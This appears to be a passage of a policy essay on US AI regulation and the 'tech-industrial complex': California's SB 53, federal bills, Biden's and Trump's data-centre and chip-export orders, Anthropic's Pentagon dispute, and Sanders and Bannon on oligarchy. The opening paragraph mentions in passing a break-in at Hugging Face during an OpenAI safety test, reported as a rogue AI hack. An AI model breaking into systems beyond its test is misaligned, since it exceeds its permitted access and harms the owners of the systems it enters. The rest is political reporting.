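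SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, for reasons unrelated to computing power. The law requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED found that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. State officials said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had proposed a stronger one in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security". Kaplan's figures support that argument, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same weakness.

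Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. In November 2026 his administration recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Two of the advisers named in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) have ties to Biden's policy: Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Rob Reich, a former senior adviser to the AI Safety Institute. The proposals go far beyond section 4.2.

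Some members of Congress want similar powers for the federal government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, which Biden's order did not do. None would override stronger state laws. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

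The states will soon provide better evidence on whether a statute would have served Biden's aims. If their legislatures replace the 10^26 threshold in 2027, the extra durability of a statute will have had little downside. If the threshold is still in force several years from now, Biden's choice to let the Commerce Department update it will look wiser, even though his successor cancelled that arrangement.

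## Is there a tech-industrial complex, and did Biden's policy help build it?

The strength of AI rules depends on the officials who enforce them, and Biden warned that technology money could capture those officials. The phrase "tech-industrial complex" can refer to two problems. The first is influence, where the owners of rich technology companies steer government and public debate toward their own interests. The second is dependence, where government and companies need each other too much to separate, as in Eisenhower's account of the arms industry. Biden's speech was about influence, while some of his critics on the left accused him of deepening the dependence.

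Claims of access, influence and dependence need different evidence. Donations and dinners show that an owner has access to a president. Showing influence requires a case where officials wanted one policy, the owner wanted another and the owner won. Signs of dependence include contracts the government cannot do without, public revenue that rises with a company's sales, and companies whose plans depend on federal land or money. A government can depend on a company even while fighting it in court.

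People who agree with Biden's warning point to how much of daily life a few companies run. According to *The tech oligarchy has been here for years* (2025), published in the newsletter Blood in the Machine two days after the speech, Google had 90% of the search market, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled two-thirds of cloud computing. An owner can turn this power over services into power over government. In December 2024, Musk used X to attack a spending bill that leaders of both parties had agreed on, and Congress passed a different one. Trump also opposed the first bill, so it is unclear how much Musk affected the result.

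### What Biden did in the week of the speech

Heer (2025), in *Joe Biden's Indictment*, welcomed the warning but called Biden "the architect of the very oligarchy he decries". Heer pointed to almost $1.3 trillion that Biden said his administration had invested in military procurement and research, and to Musk's billions in government contracts. The $1.3 trillion is weaker evidence than it seems, since much of it presumably went to ordinary weapons makers. Blood in the Machine cited a $465 million federal loan to Musk's car company, Tesla, under Obama, and the Senate's closed meeting on AI in 2023, at which Democratic leader Chuck Schumer gave technology executives a leading role.

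The same newsletter praised Biden's regulators for pursuing the technology giants but said they had started too late. His administration brought monopoly cases against Apple and Amazon, so the charge that he favoured the largest firms doesn't fit his competition policy, though it fits his AI infrastructure policy better.

On 14 January 2025, the day before the speech, Biden signed an order to open federal land to AI data centres. The Defense and Energy departments each had to look for at least three sites where companies could build centres able to train the most advanced models, with the aim of having them fully running by the end of 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the White House for nearly the same thing the previous September, according to Blood in the Machine. The Lever, an investigative news site, called the order "a huge gift to tech oligarchs".

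The terms, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), were stricter than that description suggests, although the two departments could relax them on grounds such as national security. Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House complained of "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements". But Trump's replacement order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), kept the idea of using federal land.

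| | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Companies pay all costs, including market rent for the land | Government may help with loans, grants or tax incentives |
| Power supply | New clean power to match the centre's use hour by hour | No clean-power condition |
| Model testing | Companies must sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No condition |
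| Government use of models | Companies commit, where appropriate, to offer models for national security work | No condition |
| Small firms | At least one winning bid from a group of smaller firms, if a suitable one applied | No provision |

A lease at market rent is hardly a gift, but the largest firms stood to gain most because few others could have paid for such a site and its power supply. The order is better evidence of dependence, since a developer would have trained its models on government land and, in return, let officials test those models and use them for defence. Trump dropped the companies' obligations and offered them public money. Biden's order lasted about six months and does not appear to have produced any data centres.

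A president controlled by the tech industry would probably not have issued the Commerce Department's rule on exporting AI chips, which came out on the day of the speech. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, sorting countries into tiers, and put new controls on the weights of some closed models. Large American cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build abroad, which gave them an advantage over smaller rivals. But Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported that Nvidia, whose chips the rule mainly restricted, said the rule would manipulate market outcomes and undermine American leadership.

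In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Nvidia welcomed the change, but foreign governments had also objected to the rule. The rule formally remained in place for the next 18 months while officials ignored it. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Commerce had drafted a new system of global chip permits but withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

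Commerce formally rescinded most of Biden's rule on 19 November 2026 and tightened other controls in the same document. Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that exporters now need a license if they know a data centre will rent significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also need licenses, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Wang notes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (2026) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers will face more safeguards.

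Nvidia's relief from Biden's rule is therefore decent evidence of influence, though the November controls suggest that influence has limits. Lutnick's discretion could still give the industry more reason to seek his favor.

Another chip decision fits the dependence claim more closely. In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Officials later put the arrangement into effect, according to Baker McKenzie, another law firm. The government now earns money from sales it is also supposed to restrict for security reasons, whereas in Eisenhower's time it bought from arms makers but did not take a share of their sales to others.

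### Andreessen's account of Biden's plans

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump in 2024, thinks Biden's officials were trying to build a complex of their own. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast, *Honestly*, that officials had advised him in meetings that spring not to fund AI start-ups. He said they told him AI would belong to two or three large companies that the government would control and shield from competition. Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, disputed this in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times.

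Neither side has published notes of the meetings, so the best check is what the administration did. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting models whose weights anyone can download, which many start-ups build on. The chip rule's controls on weights applied only to closed models. In the data-centre order, Biden reserved a place for smaller firms, told companies to plan for renting spare computing power to start-ups, and made officials consult the attorney general about effects on competition. Those provisions seem inconsistent with a plan to leave AI to three companies.

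Andreessen's claim about closeness between the government and AI companies is better supported. Biden did want the leading developers to report to the government, submit to its tests and supply its security agencies, and an investor could reasonably have expected this to favor companies with large legal departments. An official may also have predicted that AI would become concentrated in a few companies because training costs were rising quickly, and Andreessen may have mistaken that prediction for a plan. The public can begin requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, and those records might show what the officials said.

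Blood in the Machine reported that, soon after the election, Andreessen was apparently helping to choose officials for the new administration, a more direct form of influence than donating.

### Who won when companies and officials disagreed

Musk spent more than $250 million to help Trump win in 2024, according to federal filings cited in SBS's *Joe Biden warns of 'oligarchy taking shape in America'*. Altman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Apple's Tim Cook each gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. Days before the ceremony, DW relayed reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Amazon's Jeff Bezos would have front-row seats alongside Trump's cabinet picks.

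All this bought access, but Musk, the largest donor, soon lost an important fight. In July 2025 Trump signed a budget law that Musk had campaigned against and that ended tax credits for buyers of electric cars. Trump also threatened Musk's government contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed the contracts of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and concluded that they could not cancel most of them because the work was too important to the military and NASA. Musk's defeat over the budget law counts against the influence claim, while the government's need for SpaceX counts strongly for the dependence claim.

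The clearest case of influence on an AI decision is the June 2026 order on early access to models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that David Sacks, a technology investor who still advised Trump, secured a shorter testing window and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Sacks and a White House economic official also pushed for the clause disclaiming any licensing regime. Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, after Sacks became involved.

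This comes close to meeting the test for influence, since officials were divided and the investor's side won. But the details come from an unnamed source, and Trump was not keen on the stricter version himself, so Sacks may not have needed to persuade him. The victory was also brief, because Commerce imposed its export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the strongest evidence for the view that the state and the industry are rivals. The company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) describes two court rulings with opposite outcomes. In August a federal court in California found that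 a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

A government under the industry's control would not treat a leading AI company this way. But the dispute is consistent with a government that depends on the industry. The Pentagon was fighting over the terms on which it could use a private company's technology, and those terms matter most to a buyer that expects to rely on the product.

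The leading companies also failed to get the rules they asked for in September 2026. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to rein in work on the most advanced systems and urged policymakers to require transparency and encourage outside audits. Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay. Trump dismissed fears for humanity's survival as "a hoax" and rejected new federal rules. Doescher (2026), in the conservative commentary *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, also claims that the industry has political influence, but over Democrats, accusing them of marching "in lockstep" behind the heads of the AI labs.

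The industry was divided over how strictly to regulate AI. Sacks wanted light rules and Amodei wanted stricter ones, so almost any decision Trump made would have pleased some wealthy people in the industry. A researcher looking for regulatory capture would have to say in advance which part of the industry was supposed to be in control.

Campaign spending is another test of the industry's political power. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms, while groups favouring safety rules did well. It also thought that AI had decided few races, so the result may owe more to a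 strong year for Democrats than to voters' views on technology. Anthropic had also given $20 million to a group that supports regulation, so company money was on both sides. Spending on this scale could still make individual legislators cautious, an effect that election results measure poorly.

On this evidence, the dependence claim is the stronger of the two. Technology owners have had unusual access and won some important decisions, but they have also lost to Trump, to voters and to each other. The government relies on a few companies for rockets, chips and advanced AI, and those companies increasingly need its permission to sell. Biden contributed to this dependence, partly through subsidies. In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paid for largely with grants promised under Biden's 2022 chip law. But SpaceX's role in defence and space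 began before Biden's presidency, and the revenue share on chips was Trump's idea.

### Sanders, Bannon and the Democrats

The word "oligarchy" has spread more widely than "tech-industrial complex", and Biden was not the main person spreading it. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, had used it for years. Heer wrote that Biden sounded possessed by Sanders's spirit. Sanders quoted the speech the next day when he questioned Scott Bessent, Trump's nominee for treasury secretary. Bessent replied that Biden had just given the Presidential Medal of Freedom to two people who would qualify as oligarchs. Heer identified them as the billionaires George Soros and David Rubenstein.

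Senator Bernie Sanders spent much of 2025 speaking to large crowds about oligarchy and then turned to AI, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act*. *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, from his Senate office, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% of Americans thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, and 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. These figures show distrust, which is politically useful to Sanders, but they can't show whether the companies control anyone.

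On 3 September 2026 Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems more capable than people. He said humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Unlike Biden, who wanted America to lead the world in AI, Sanders wants to stop part of the technology and negotiate a pause with China.

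Other Democrats have been more cautious. Sargent (2026) thought, in *The Real Reason Obama’s Harsh Warning to Dems About AI*, that most of them had roughly the right position but argued for it too narrowly to convey what was at stake.

On 15 September Sanders shared a stage in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump and an architect of his 2016 victory. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the event. Sanders said that a handful of the world's richest people had made virtually all the decisions about AI, and he challenged AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want serious safeguards. Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He also accused the companies of wanting to keep the profits while the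 public bore the risks, including possible bailouts.

The two men disagree about what the government should do. Sanders wants Congress to legislate and the president to seek a treaty with Beijing. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology, and would prefer Trump to act by executive order because legislation would take too long.
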